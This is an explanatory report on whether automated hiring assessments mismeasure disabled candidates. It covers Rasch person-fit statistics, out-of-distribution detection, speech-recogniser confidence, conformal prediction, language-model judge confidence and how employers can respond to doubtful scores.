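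Binns and Kirkham argue that fairness for disabled people needs a different approach than fairness by race or sex does, partly because the duty to make adjustments concerns one person's disadvantage, not a group's average. British law also lets an employer treat disabled people more favourably than others, which it generally can't do for one sex or race. In their example of a video interview, the employer might give less weight to the software's score for a candidate with a speech impairment.

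Data protection law makes that harder to automate. As UK law stood in 2021, software could use a person's disability to make a significant decision without human involvement only with explicit consent or on one of a few narrow public-interest grounds. Consent is doubtful when an employer has power over the applicant. Binns and Kirkham point out that an employer could break equality law by ignoring the disability and data protection law by taking it into account. The simplest way to avoid this is to have a person make the decision.

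Group comparisons are still worth doing. An individual has to notice the problem, prove it and often pay for a legal claim, and Binns and Kirkham describe enforcement that depends on individuals as weak. An audit can find a fault that nobody has reported, and its figures can support a claim of indirect discrimination. An employer should investigate a gap between groups, but it should never refuse someone an adjustment because the groups' rates are equal.

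## Finding unusual answer patterns in one person's results

Comparing groups can't show whether one candidate's score is sound. *Person fit* is how well one person's pattern of answers matches what a measurement model predicts for someone of that ability. If someone gets hard questions right and easy ones wrong, something other than ability may have affected the answers. Walker (2016) writes in *Validity, Model-Data Fit, and Person Response Functions in Educational Assessment* that testing programmes mostly check how well their model fits the questions and the test as a whole, not individuals.

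### The Rasch model

To say that a pattern is unusual, we need a model that predicts each answer. One of the simplest is the *Rasch model*, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

chance of a right answer = e^(ability − difficulty) ÷ (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. When they are equal, the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability is 1 unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is 2 units higher, 88%. If ability is 1 unit lower, the chance is 27%, and if it is 2 units lower, 12%.

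Under this model, the ability estimate depends only on how many questions a person gets right, not on which ones. Two people who get the same number right on the same test therefore receive the same estimate, even if one of them has a very odd pattern of answers. Person fit takes into account which questions each person got right.

### Two candidates with five right answers

Suppose a test has ten questions about the same skill. Candidates type five answers and speak the other five. Each set has one question at each difficulty from −2 to 2. The first candidate gets every typed question right and every spoken question wrong. The second gets the five easiest questions right.

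| Difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer at ability 0 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| First candidate, typed | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| First candidate, spoken | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Second candidate, typed | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Second candidate, spoken | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

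Both candidates have an estimated ability of 0, because a person of that ability would get five right on average.

One of the most popular person-fit statistics is *lz*, as Sinharay (2026) notes in *Simplicity Above Elegance*. To calculate it, the analyst finds how likely each of the person's actual answers was at the estimated ability, takes the natural logarithm of each probability and adds them up. The total is the *log-likelihood*, and it is lower when the answers are more surprising. Then:

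lz = (log-likelihood − expected log-likelihood) ÷ standard deviation of the log-likelihood

The expected value (−5.18) and standard deviation (1.57) are the same for both candidates because they depend only on the estimated ability and the difficulties.

First candidate: (−9.15 + 5.18) ÷ 1.57 = about −2.5

Second candidate: (−3.15 + 5.18) ÷ 1.57 = about +1.3

If the model holds and the test is long, lz roughly follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The usual cut-off of −1.645 marks the lowest 5% of that curve. The first candidate's lz is well below the cut-off, while the second's is above it, with answers slightly more orderly than the model predicts.

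The formula doesn't include whether a question was spoken. Someone who got questions of the same difficulty right and wrong, but in a random mixture of formats, would also have an lz of −2.5. A person has to look at the first candidate's answers to notice that the right and wrong ones are split by format.

### A disadvantage on every question

Now suppose that an impairment makes every question harder for a candidate by the same amount, d. The exponent in the Rasch model becomes:

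ability − (difficulty + d) = (ability − d) − difficulty

The candidate then has the same chance of getting each question right as an unimpaired person whose ability is lower by d. Any given pattern of answers is as likely from one as from the other, so the two can't be distinguished by any statistic calculated from the answers alone. Adding more questions with the same disadvantage doesn't help.

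The second candidate could be such a person. If their true ability is 2 but pain or an awkward screen layout makes every question 2 units harder, they would get about five right instead of about eight. Their lz would not show this, so an employer can't treat a normal lz as evidence that a score is accurate.

In *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests*, Humphry and Montuoro (2021) make the same point about groups. Fitting the model makes the predicted number of right answers equal the actual number, so a bias across the whole test leaves no gap between them. They propose comparing results on different parts of a test, or adding questions on the same construct to use as a reference.

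A person's results on the typed questions can be a baseline for their results on the spoken ones, but if cerebral palsy affects both their speech and hand movement, the comparison will show only the difference between the two disadvantages.

Other outside evidence includes past performance and what the person says about the test. D.K.'s manager at Intuit used both when one of her scores didn't match the rest of her record.

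*The Extent of Mismeasurement for Aberrant Examinees* (2010) examined 674 ten-year-olds who took a commercial maths test, 80 of whom had unusual answer patterns. The researchers interviewed 31 of those 80 pupils and their teachers, then adjusted the pupils' scores based on the interviews. The adjusted scores fitted the model better than chance would explain, but only some of the adjustments suggested that the test had seriously mismeasured the pupil.

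Teachers' judgements of pupils' ability differed from the test results more often for the flagged pupils, and partly predicted the adjustments. The interviews covered only flagged pupils, so they can't show how many other pupils had ordinary-looking answers but inaccurate scores. An employer considering an internal promotion may have a similar judgement in its performance records. For an outside applicant, a second format is usually more practical.

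### Short tests miss most problems

The first candidate's pattern is extreme. A more realistic impairment might make each spoken question 2 units harder, which would reduce a 50% chance of a correct answer to 12%. People with this impairment would often still get the easiest spoken questions right and the hardest typed ones wrong. One of them might get the four easiest typed questions and the easiest spoken question right, which gives an lz of almost exactly 0.

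There are 252 ways to get five questions right out of ten, and the Rasch model gives the probability of each. Adding up these probabilities shows how well lz works for people with five right answers. The second rule in the table compares the two formats directly.

| Rule | Unaffected people flagged | Affected people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| lz below −1.645 | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| At least four typed questions right and at most one spoken | 4.8% | 41.8% |

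lz is less than twice as likely to flag an affected person as an unaffected one. Even on a test with 40 questions of the same kind, it would find only about 13% of affected people who got half the questions right. A rule that flagged anyone with at least 13 typed answers and at most seven spoken answers right would find roughly three-quarters of them.

Sinharay makes the general point that when testers expect a particular kind of problem, a statistic designed for that problem may detect it better. An employer worried about speech software should therefore compare spoken and typed results directly. The employer would still have to check whether the software caused any gap, since some people explain things better in writing.

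An unusual pattern also distorts the ability estimate, as *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* points out. The first candidate's failed spoken answers lower the estimate to 0. At that level, a wrong answer to a medium-difficulty spoken question is unsurprising, although it would be surprising from someone who got every typed question right. The study developed a procedure that repeatedly improves the ability estimate before calculating lz.

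Most flags will be false alarms if few candidates are affected. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates have the disadvantage with spoken questions and the rates in the table apply to everyone. With lz, an employer would flag about two of those 20 and 55 of the others. By comparing formats, it would flag about eight of the 20 and 47 of the others. Either rule might be a reasonable basis for offering a second format, but neither would justify rejecting anyone.

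### Corrected versions of lz

The analyst fits the ability estimate to the same answers that lz then checks, but the usual calculation treats that estimate as the person's true ability. The fitting makes lz vary less than the bell curve implies, so plain lz tends to flag too few unusual answer patterns, even on long tests.

In 2001 the statistician Tom Snijders published a correction, and the corrected statistic is known as *lz\**. Sinharay derives a simpler formula for it:

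corrected variance = ordinary variance − variance of the ability estimate × (sum of slope × log-odds)²

The slope is how fast the chance of a right answer rises with ability. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a right answer are ability minus difficulty. Analysts replace the ordinary standard deviation with the square root of the corrected variance.

For the two candidates above, the easy and hard questions cancel out in the sum, so the correction changes nothing. It matters more for people with high or low scores. Someone who misses only one of the easiest and one of the hardest questions gets eight right and has an lz of about −1.5, which the correction lowers to about −2.0, past the cut-off.

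However, this correction relies on the test being long. A corrected value of −2.0 or lower should occur by chance in about 2% of cases, but on this ten-question test, about 6% of people with eight right answers would have one. The first candidate's lz of −2.5 is also less unusual than the bell curve implies. The curve gives a chance of about 0.6%, but the true figure for people with five right answers is 2.2%.

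Sinharay simulated people whose answers followed the model, so every flag was a false alarm. On a 12-question test, a common version of lz\* flagged 1.7% of them when it should have flagged 1%, and 5.8% when it should have flagged 5%. The version Sinharay recommends flagged 1.2% and 4.2%. With 72 questions, the common version was closer to its targets, at 1.3% and 5.0%.

*Efficient corrections for standardized person fit statistics* proposes three more corrections that account for both the estimated ability and the limited number of questions. In its simulations, these corrections kept false alarms under control and still detected a reasonable share of unusual patterns. For a very short Rasch test, an analyst can avoid the approximation by having a computer list every pattern with the same number of right answers, as in the example.

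Person-fit analysis is still unsuitable for an interview with four or five questions. The model needs reliable estimates of each question's difficulty, based on answers from many earlier candidates, and four or five answers give very little information about a candidate's pattern.

### What researchers found among disabled pupils

*Differential person functioning* is the individual counterpart of DIF. Perkins (2013), in *Differential Person Functioning*, defines it as an unexpected difference between how a person should perform on a set of questions and how they do. She cites 2009 work by her adviser, George Engelhard, to support studying such differences more systematically. In her view, even one affected person matters, because their score may not be valid, and talking to them can help explain why.

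Perkins tested these ideas on third-grade maths and reading results from a statewide American test. She looked at erased answers, poverty, gender and proficiency, but not disability. The most detailed figures for disabled pupils come from Pohl, Südkamp and colleagues (2016), in *Testing Students with Special Educational Needs in Large-Scale Assessments*. They studied the reading tests of 401 ninth graders at German special schools for pupils with general learning disabilities. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of about 13,900 pupils in ordinary schools, then checked how well each disabled pupil's answers fitted those estimates.

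Their statistic, called *outfit*, is the average over all questions of:

(actual answer − expected answer)² ÷ variance of the answer

A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and the expected score is the candidate's chance of answering correctly. Outfit should be about 1. On the ten-question test, outfit is 2.3 for the first candidate and 0.4 for the second.

Pohl and colleagues found that 77 pupils (19.2%) had an outfit above 1.5, where answers add little useful information. Of these, 20 (5% of the whole group) were above 2, where answers are random enough to distort the measurement. The researchers acknowledge that such cut-offs are partly arbitrary. We also can't tell how much of the 19.2% is related to disability without the same percentages for pupils in ordinary schools.

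Random guessing explained only a minority of the flags. A separate model identified 22 pupils as probably guessing throughout, and 18 of them had an outfit above 1.5. The other 59 flagged pupils answered unusually for some other reason. Misfit was slightly more common among pupils who skipped complicated questions or didn't finish (21%) than among the rest (18%).

Ten of the 32 questions also differed noticeably in difficulty between the disabled pupils and the others. Early questions tended to be relatively harder for the disabled pupils, possibly because these pupils needed time to get used to the test. Pohl and colleagues suggest adding practice questions, which would also be a cheap way to improve most job tests.

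They conclude that the test gave adequate, comparable scores for the disabled pupils whose answers fitted the model. That conclusion is too strong if every question was harder by the same amount for some of those pupils. They acknowledge this problem in their group analysis.

### Cheating, carelessness or impairment

A misfit statistic doesn't identify the cause of an unusual pattern. *Identifying person misfit using the person backward stepwise reliability curve (PBRC)* lists more than a dozen possible causes, including guessing, inattention, rushing, faking and skipping questions. Testing companies also use these statistics to look for fraud. If they treat every flag as a sign of misconduct, they may accuse disabled people whose answers look unusual because the test suited them badly.

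A speech impairment that the software can't handle would explain the first candidate's answers, and so would a chatbot that supplied the typed ones. The pattern of right and wrong answers is the same in both cases, but the spoken results are probably too low if the cause is an impairment, and the typed results are probably too high if it is a chatbot.

*Re-interpreting aberrant responses in educational and psychological assessments* (Maddox and Zumbo, 2026) proposes first identifying unexpected answer patterns without assuming a cause, then separately investigating how the person, the questions and the testing conditions may have interacted. Maddox and Zumbo accept that response data can help reveal cheating or disengagement, but want a high burden of proof before anyone classifies a person that way. They discuss neurodiverse and disabled test takers in particular.

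They also point out that an ordinary answer can come from an unusual process, such as a lucky guess. This matters for people who use assistive technology. Newer systems also analyse timing and clicks, and a screen reader changes these even when every answer fits the model.

Sinharay advises against relying on person fit alone in fraud investigations, and recommends combining it with evidence such as seating charts, video or follow-up interviews. For a possible accessibility problem, the employer should first ask the candidate neutrally whether anything went wrong, without asking about diagnoses. A recording of the spoken answers would also help, since a listener may find that the software mistranscribed the first candidate's correct answers.

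Repeating the test can also help. Panayides and Tymms (2013), in *Investigating whether aberrant response behaviour in classroom maths tests*, found that the students whose answers misfitted on one maths test were not the same ones who misfitted on another. They question whether carelessness or guessing, often treated as habits, explains misfit. Repeatedly doing worse in spoken tests than in typed ones is therefore much stronger evidence of a lasting barrier than one flagged result. But consistent results don't rule out a barrier, because a disadvantage that affects every question in both sittings would lower both scores without producing misfit.

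## Whether AI models can tell that a person is outside what they know

A pattern of right and wrong answers can't reveal a disadvantage that affects every question equally. But scoring software processes the recording or text itself, so it might detect that a candidate's speech or writing is unlike anything it was trained on. Several methods are designed to give such a warning. Each catches some failures, but none directly measures whether a score is wrong.

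### An unusual answer and a wrong score

A case is *out-of-distribution* if it is unlike those from which a model learned. OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026) uses the word "outlier" for a person whose data lie outside, or at the edge of, the examples a model learned from. Such a person is more likely to get a wrong score, but an unusual answer and a wrong score are different things:

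| | Score about right | Score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking answer | A fluent speaker whom the software transcribes well | A speaker whose misheard words the software has replaced with fluent, plausible ones |
| Unusual answer | Someone who uses a communication device and gives a short but complete answer, which the software marks on its content | Someone who stammers and loses marks for pauses |

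A detector of unusual answers flags the people in the bottom row, but an employer wants to find those in the right-hand column. Even a perfect detector would raise a false alarm about the person with the communication device and miss the speaker whose words the software replaced.

### Measuring distance from the training data

The Trust Meter is a guidance document to help organisations follow Canada's voluntary standard on accessible AI. The Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University published it in May 2026, with funding from the Standards Council of Canada. It recommends adding a step that compares each new case with the training examples before the system responds, so that unusual cases can go to a person. Developers can choose the technique, but the document requires them to validate it on the data the system will process in use. An employer that buys a scorer usually can't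 add this step itself, because it has no access to the training data or the model's internal workings.

One common technique uses the model's *internal representation*, the long list of numbers into which a neural network converts an answer before scoring it. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far these numbers are from the training average, allowing for how much they normally vary and how they vary together:

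distance² = (answer − average)ᵀ × (covariance matrix)⁻¹ × (answer − average)

If the numbers vary independently, this is the sum of the squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations.

Suppose a scorer represents each answer by two independent numbers, pace and length. Training answers average 150 words a minute (standard deviation 20) and 180 words in length (standard deviation 40). If both follow a bell curve, 95% of training answers have a distance below about 2.4.

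| Candidate | Words a minute | Words in answer | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a communication device | 50 | 60 | 5.8 |
| Has moderate dysarthria | 130 | 150 | 1.3 |

The detector flags the first candidate, whose synthetic voice is easy to transcribe, but passes the second, whose speech the software is much more likely to garble. Real representations contain hundreds of numbers, and some of them may respond to garbled text. But the model learned them by training to predict scores, which doesn't specifically require recognizing transcription errors.

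Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no small adjustment can fix this. They trained a network to distinguish photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector based on Mahalanobis distance could recognise dogs as unfamiliar. They measured its *AUROC*, here the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar case as more unusual than a random familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The detector scored 0.537 because the network had never needed to learn the features that separate dogs from cats.

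A second kind of detector relies on a model being unsure which label to give an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues tested this on 14 image models, setting each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did worse, accepting over 90% of the examples from two other collections. Some of those examples involved the same task, so the model may have judged many of them correctly despite their unfamiliar source.

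Uncertainty also produces false alarms. The image models were uncertain about familiar photographs that contained several objects, because more than one label was correct. An interview scorer may likewise be uncertain about an ordinary answer that falls between a 3 and a 4.

Developers can train a detector on unusual cases, but it may then recognise only similar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classed bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice. A detector trained on speakers with cerebral palsy might similarly miss people who stammer.

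Another remedy is to train the model to be unsure about unusual inputs. Researchers who tested this found that it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures, which the model should have been able to handle. They therefore advise developers to decide whether a model should handle a kind of variation or flag it. For a speech impairment that many applicants have, handling it is clearly better, because a flag still leaves the person without a score.

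These experiments used pictures and short texts. No tests of such detectors on dysarthric speech, stammering or disabled people's writing in an assessment appear to have been published. The detectors might do better on severe dysarthria than on the dogs, because it sounds very different from most training recordings. A vendor that has compared human and software marks for disabled people's answers, as described earlier, could test a detector by counting how many wrong scores it catches and how many correct ones it flags.

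### Unscorable answers and uncertain transcripts

Some essay-marking systems have long left certain answers unscored. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) describes how e-rater, ETS's essay-marking software, withholds a score if its warning flags identify an essay as unscorable. Another system, the Intelligent Essay Assessor, estimates how confidently it can score an answer and sends doubtful ones to human raters. In later research on short answers, such referrals eliminated serious errors on roughly half the test data.

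A filter for unscorable answers catches the problems its designers thought of, typically blank, very short or off-topic answers. It takes little effort to add and is worth having, but it would miss most garbled transcripts, which are rarely empty.

E-rater has another check, which compares the software's mark with a human rater's and sends the essay to a second rater if the two differ too much. This can catch errors the software makes with high confidence, because the first rater marks the essay independently. But it requires a person to read every essay, an expense most buyers of automated scoring want to avoid.

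For spoken answers, the speech recogniser can also provide a warning, because many recognisers give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested these scores in nine recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings. Low scores flagged between 36% and 64% of the errors, depending on the recogniser, and about half the flagged words were correct. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each transcript after seeing the errors.

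A recogniser gives no confidence score to the words it leaves out. The recognisers in this test omitted 7,489 words. If a recogniser skips a key sentence, every remaining word may still have a high score.

Average confidence over a whole transcript was a better guide. In all nine recognisers, transcripts with lower average confidence tended to have more errors, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.88. But a confidence cut-off for one recogniser won't suit another. Google's recogniser had an average confidence of 0.94 and an error rate of 24%, while IBM's had an average confidence of 0.87 and an error rate of 15%.

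A confidence cut-off based on ordinary speakers may not suit disabled speakers either. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2025) examined 633 utterances by people with mild to moderate dysarthria. The recogniser got 10.83% of the words wrong. Even the utterances with below-average confidence had a mean confidence of 0.954, so a cut-off of 0.9 would probably have missed most of them. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since a language model used to correct the transcripts fixed more in the less confident utterances.

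Correcting a transcript can also remove the warning. When the language model did not have the confidence scores, the error rate on these utterances nearly doubled, to 20.01%. In one example, it changed "teased", which the recogniser had transcribed correctly, to the more common word "asked". When its instructions included the scores, the error rate was 10.58%, slightly lower than with no correction. A vendor that corrects transcripts should therefore keep the original words and their confidence scores, and base any warning on those.

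### Conformal prediction and its limit

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single score with a set of possible scores that has a stated chance, such as 90%, of containing the right one. It can be added to almost any scoring model:

1. Collect answers that human raters have marked and that the model did not learn from. Suppose there are 99.
2. For each answer, find the probability the model gave to the human mark, and subtract it from 1. The result is large when the model was badly wrong.
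3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new answer, keep every score to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

If the model gives the scores 1 to 5 probabilities of 5%, 20%, 45%, 25% and 5%, the set is 2, 3 and 4. An employer could accept the model's score when the set contains only one, and have a person mark the rest.

Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025), in *Beyond the Score*, applied this method to three collections of English essays. The sets of scores it produced included the human mark for 88% to 95% of essays, against a target of 90%. On an 11-score scale, the sets contained about three scores on average. On a test with three bands, one model's sets averaged 2.3 bands, which is of very little use to an examiner.

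The 90% is an average over everyone. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates have severe dysarthria. The sets could be right for 900 of the other 980 candidates and wrong for all 20, and the method would still have met its target. The sets for those 20 could also be narrow, because a model that is confident in a wrong score produces a narrow set around it.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a method could do better without making assumptions about the data. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had already ruled out a useful guarantee for each individual. When people's characteristics vary continuously, no two people are exactly alike, so the data can't rule out that the usual relationship breaks down for a particular person. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage for everyone would have to allow for this,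 and its prediction ranges would be infinitely wide on average. On a scale from 1 to 5, its prediction set would nearly always contain every score.

Barber and colleagues then weakened the demand. They asked for a guarantee that holds within every possible group above a certain size, so that a method could fail a few scattered individuals but not, say, 2% of all candidates together. One way to get this is to make the ordinary guarantee much stricter. If a group makes up a share *g* of candidates, then:

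share of all candidates with a wrong set ≥ *g* × share of the group with a wrong set

Keeping the overall error rate below 0.02 × 10% = 0.2% guarantees an error rate below 10% within any group that makes up 2% of candidates. The sets must then be right for 99.8% of all candidates, so they will usually be very wide. With fewer than 499 marked answers, the method can only return the full scale. The main theorem shows that no assumption-free method can do substantially better than this crude one.

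The result still allows a guarantee within groups that the vendor chooses in advance. To get one, the vendor collects marked answers from each group and repeats the steps above for each group separately. Each group needs at least nine answers for 90% sets, but a sample that small could easily be unrepresentative, so the vendor should collect many more.

A vendor could calibrate separately for groups that aren't based on diagnoses, such as typed answers, answers through an interpreter and answers with low transcription confidence, so nobody would have to disclose a disability. The guarantee would still hold only on average within each group, so someone unlike the rest of their group could be badly served.

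All these guarantees assume that new candidates resemble the people in the calibration sample. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a change in topics or candidates could weaken the guarantees. The sets also inherit any unfairness in the human marks.

### Asking a language model how sure it is

An employer that uses a general-purpose language model as a scorer can ask it to state its confidence, but the answer is often too high. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges significantly overstated how often they were right. Stated confidence could still be useful if it were lower for wrong scores than for right ones, since the employer could then send the scores with the lowest stated confidence to a person.

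Burleigh tested this on 2,100 scoring decisions about conversations in which school pupils explained their maths to a chatbot. Three experts had judged whether each pupil met a criterion, and the majority view counted as correct. Three small language models made the same judgements and stated the probability that each was right. AUROC here is the chance that a model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct decision than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

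| Model | All decisions | Experts agreed | Experts split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.876 | 0.620 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 0.778 | 0.595 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 0.720 | 0.512 |

Haiku's confidence was a good guide overall, while Flash-Lite used only three values, all close to 100%. For all three models, confidence was much less informative in the 213 cases where the experts disagreed, partly because the majority view is less reliable in those cases. Still, answers from people with unusual speech or writing may well be among those that divide human markers.

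Burleigh also simulated a system that sent Haiku's least confident decisions, about 7% of the total, to a larger model. Haiku had made about 174 errors, and the system sent 139 decisions to the larger model. Even if all 139 had been wrong, about 35 errors would have remained among the decisions Haiku kept, and the real number must be higher because some of the 139 were right. The larger model didn't fully solve the hard cases either. Its agreement with the experts on them was 0.47, compared with 0.21 for Haiku, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

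Burleigh points out that a model's confidence might also depend on something superficial, such as the length of the conversation. If long conversations lower a model's confidence, it could give a wrong score with high confidence to a person who communicates in very few words. Burleigh's data covered four maths questions and did not identify disabled pupils, so they can't show whether this happens.

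Instead of asking for a number, an employer can have the model mark the same answer several times and see whether the marks differ. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, compared 14 ways of measuring this disagreement, using 14 models and 14 questions. Each model marked each answer five times. The best measure on average was a simple one, the *entropy* of the marks:

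entropy = −sum of (share of each mark × ln of that share)

If the five marks are 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy is 0.67. If all five marks are the same, the entropy is 0. More elaborate measures, which compared the models' written reasons, did worse on average. The ranking of the measures varied more between questions than between models, so an employer should test its choice of measure on its own questions.

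Repeated marking detects inconsistent scores, so it can miss an error that a model makes every time. If all five runs use the same garbled transcript, they may all give the answer a 1, with an entropy of 0. To expose that error, the vendor would also have to vary the input, for example by transcribing the recording with two different recognisers and comparing the scores.

A vendor may offer to correct a model's overconfidence by adjusting its stated probabilities to match past results. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a 2026 study of language-model judges, notes that earlier research had not tested whether this adjustment still works when applied to a different task. The vendor should therefore test the adjustment on answers to the employer's own questions, including answers from disabled people.

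### Noticing that evidence is missing

A model may assign high confidence to its score even when it has too little evidence for a verdict on the candidate. Alsayed tested a procedure meant to separate poor answers from incomplete ones. Its verdict can be advance, do not advance, or defer, which means withholding a decision.

A language model wrote the 540 interview answers used in the test, which covered software engineering, customer support and operations. For each of 60 scenarios, the model wrote three answers that showed the skill, three that showed bad practice and three that left out necessary information. The three answers of each kind were meant to say the same thing in different styles.

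Alsayed compared four methods:

- *Plain scoring* gives each of three criteria a mark from 1 to 4. It advances candidates with an average of at least 3, rejects those with 1.5 or less, and defers the rest.
- *Evidence labelling* instead classifies the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient, and bases the verdict on those labels.
- *Quotation checking* adds a test of whether the words the model cites as evidence really occur in the answer. One criterion with verified negative evidence leads to rejection, verified positive evidence on all three leads to advancement, and anything else leads to deferral.
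- *The full procedure* also compares the three styles. If a separate check finds that the three answers mean the same, the procedure defers all of them unless all three get the same verdict to advance or reject.

Alsayed finalized the rules after trying them on 108 of the answers, then ran them on a validation set of 216 and a final test set of another 216. *Coverage* is the share of answers that got a decision instead of a deferral. *Disagreement* is the share of those decisions that differed from a reference verdict.

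| Method | Coverage, final test | Disagreement, final test | Coverage, validation | Disagreement, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scoring | 71.3% | 1.95% (3 of 154) | 66.7% | 6.2% |
| Evidence labelling | 92.6% | 4.5% (9 of 200) | 91.7% | 13.1% |
| Quotation checking | 90.3% | 4.1% (8 of 195) | 88.9% | 13.5% |
| Full procedure | 85.2% | 3.8% (7 of 184) | 76.9% | 9.0% |

The full procedure disagreed with the references less often than evidence labelling did, but it also decided fewer cases. Plain scoring disagreed least often in both sets, and decided the fewest cases. A method can reduce disagreement just by deferring the hard cases, so these figures don't show which method judges best. A fairer comparison would have every method defer the same number of answers.

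The comparison of styles added little in the final test. Of the 11 extra deferrals it caused, ten replaced decisions that had agreed with the reference. Those ten came from five groups in which two versions of an answer had received "advance" and the third "defer". The comparison was more useful in the validation set, where 11 of its 26 extra deferrals replaced decisions that had disagreed with the reference.

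The step would also be hard to use in a real interview. A candidate gives only one version of an answer, so the employer would need software to write the others, and the software might change the meaning.

The final test included 72 answers written to leave out necessary information, and evidence labelling still produced a decision on 58 of them. All six of its unsupported decisions to advance someone were in this group. But the references deferred a decision on only 22 of all 216 answers, so at least 50 of those 72 had a definite reference verdict. Either the model that wrote the answers often included enough evidence, or the reference verdicts didn't account for the gaps, and the study doesn't show which.

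The references are a weak standard because the same family of AI models that wrote the answers also produced most of the references. No disabled people or real applicants took part. The 216 test answers came from only 24 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 216 independent answers would be. Alsayed acknowledges these limits and doesn't claim that the procedure improves hiring.

The quotation check is also weak when the software garbles a candidate's speech, because it confirms that the cited words are in the transcript, but the candidate may never have said them. The insufficient-evidence label could help this candidate more. If the garbling makes an answer incomprehensible, a deferral is much fairer than the lowest mark. But if the garbling turns a sensible action into a foolish one, the procedure will find negative evidence, verify the quotation and reject the candidate.

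### Failures and methods compared

The entries below are judgements based on how each method works and on the tests above, because nobody appears to have compared all six on disabled candidates. "Model's confidence" covers both stated confidence and repeated marking.

| What went wrong | Distance detector | Unscorable filter | Transcription confidence | Conformal set | Model's confidence | Evidence check |
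|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recording contains almost no speech | Often | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually |
| The software misheard many words | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| The transcript leaves out a key sentence | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Fluent but wrong words replaced the candidate's | Rarely | No | Rarely, and only if the vendor keeps the original scores | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
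| The scorer counts pauses or brevity against the skill | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| The candidate couldn't follow the question | Rarely | If the answer is off-topic | No | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| The human marks used as the standard are unfair to this person | No | No | No | No | No | No |

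## Deciding what happens when a score is in doubt

A warning that a score may be wrong is useful only if somebody acts on it. The employer can choose from five main responses.

| Response | Cost | Delay | Comparability | Who bears a remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the score and attach a warning | Almost nothing | None | Doubtful, since the score may not mean the same as other people's | The candidate |
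| Have a person rescore the answer | Some of a trained marker's time | Hours or days | Good, if the marker uses the same criteria | The candidate, if the marker is wrong too |
| Offer another format | Staff time, and sometimes an interpreter or equipment | Days or weeks | Fair to good, if the vendor has compared the formats | The candidate, who also has to do a second test |
| Use other evidence, such as a work sample | High the first time, lower afterwards | Days or weeks | Weak, unless everyone does the same task | Shared between candidate and employer |
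| Drop the requirement | Low | None | Good if dropped for everyone, weaker if for one person | The employer, if the job needed the skill after all |

A warning on its own does little to help the candidate. A recruiter can't tell whether the score is too high or too low, and may prefer someone without a warning. Like the old flags on accommodated SAT scores, the warning may also suggest that the candidate is disabled.

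Whether to rescore an answer or offer another format depends on which of the errors described earlier occurred. Playing the recording and asking the candidate about it takes a few minutes and spares people from repeating an interview that was fine.

If only some candidates do a work sample, their results won't be on the same scale as interview scores. The employer can reduce this problem by setting a minimum standard in advance and checking only whether each person meets it.

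Dropping the requirement makes sense if the job doesn't need the skill, or if the employer already has good evidence that the person has it. The employer should then treat the score as missing, not as zero. If the employer retests the person, it should decide which result will count before it sees the new one, so that nobody can pick the score they prefer.

### What a detector finds among 1,000 candidates

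Suppose an automated interview misjudges 50 of 1,000 candidates. A detector catches 60% of those 50 and wrongly flags 4% of the other 950.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Score right | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

About 44% of the flags are correct, compared with 5% if the employer picked people at random. At 20 minutes per interview, a marker needs about 23 hours to review the 68 flagged interviews and 333 hours to review them all. The detector is therefore worth having, even though most of the people it flags have accurate scores.

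The 20 people it misses get results that look normal. A more sensitive setting would find some of them but wrongly flag more of the other candidates. If it caught 90% of the errors and wrongly flagged 20% of the other candidates, the employer would have 235 people to review and would still miss five.

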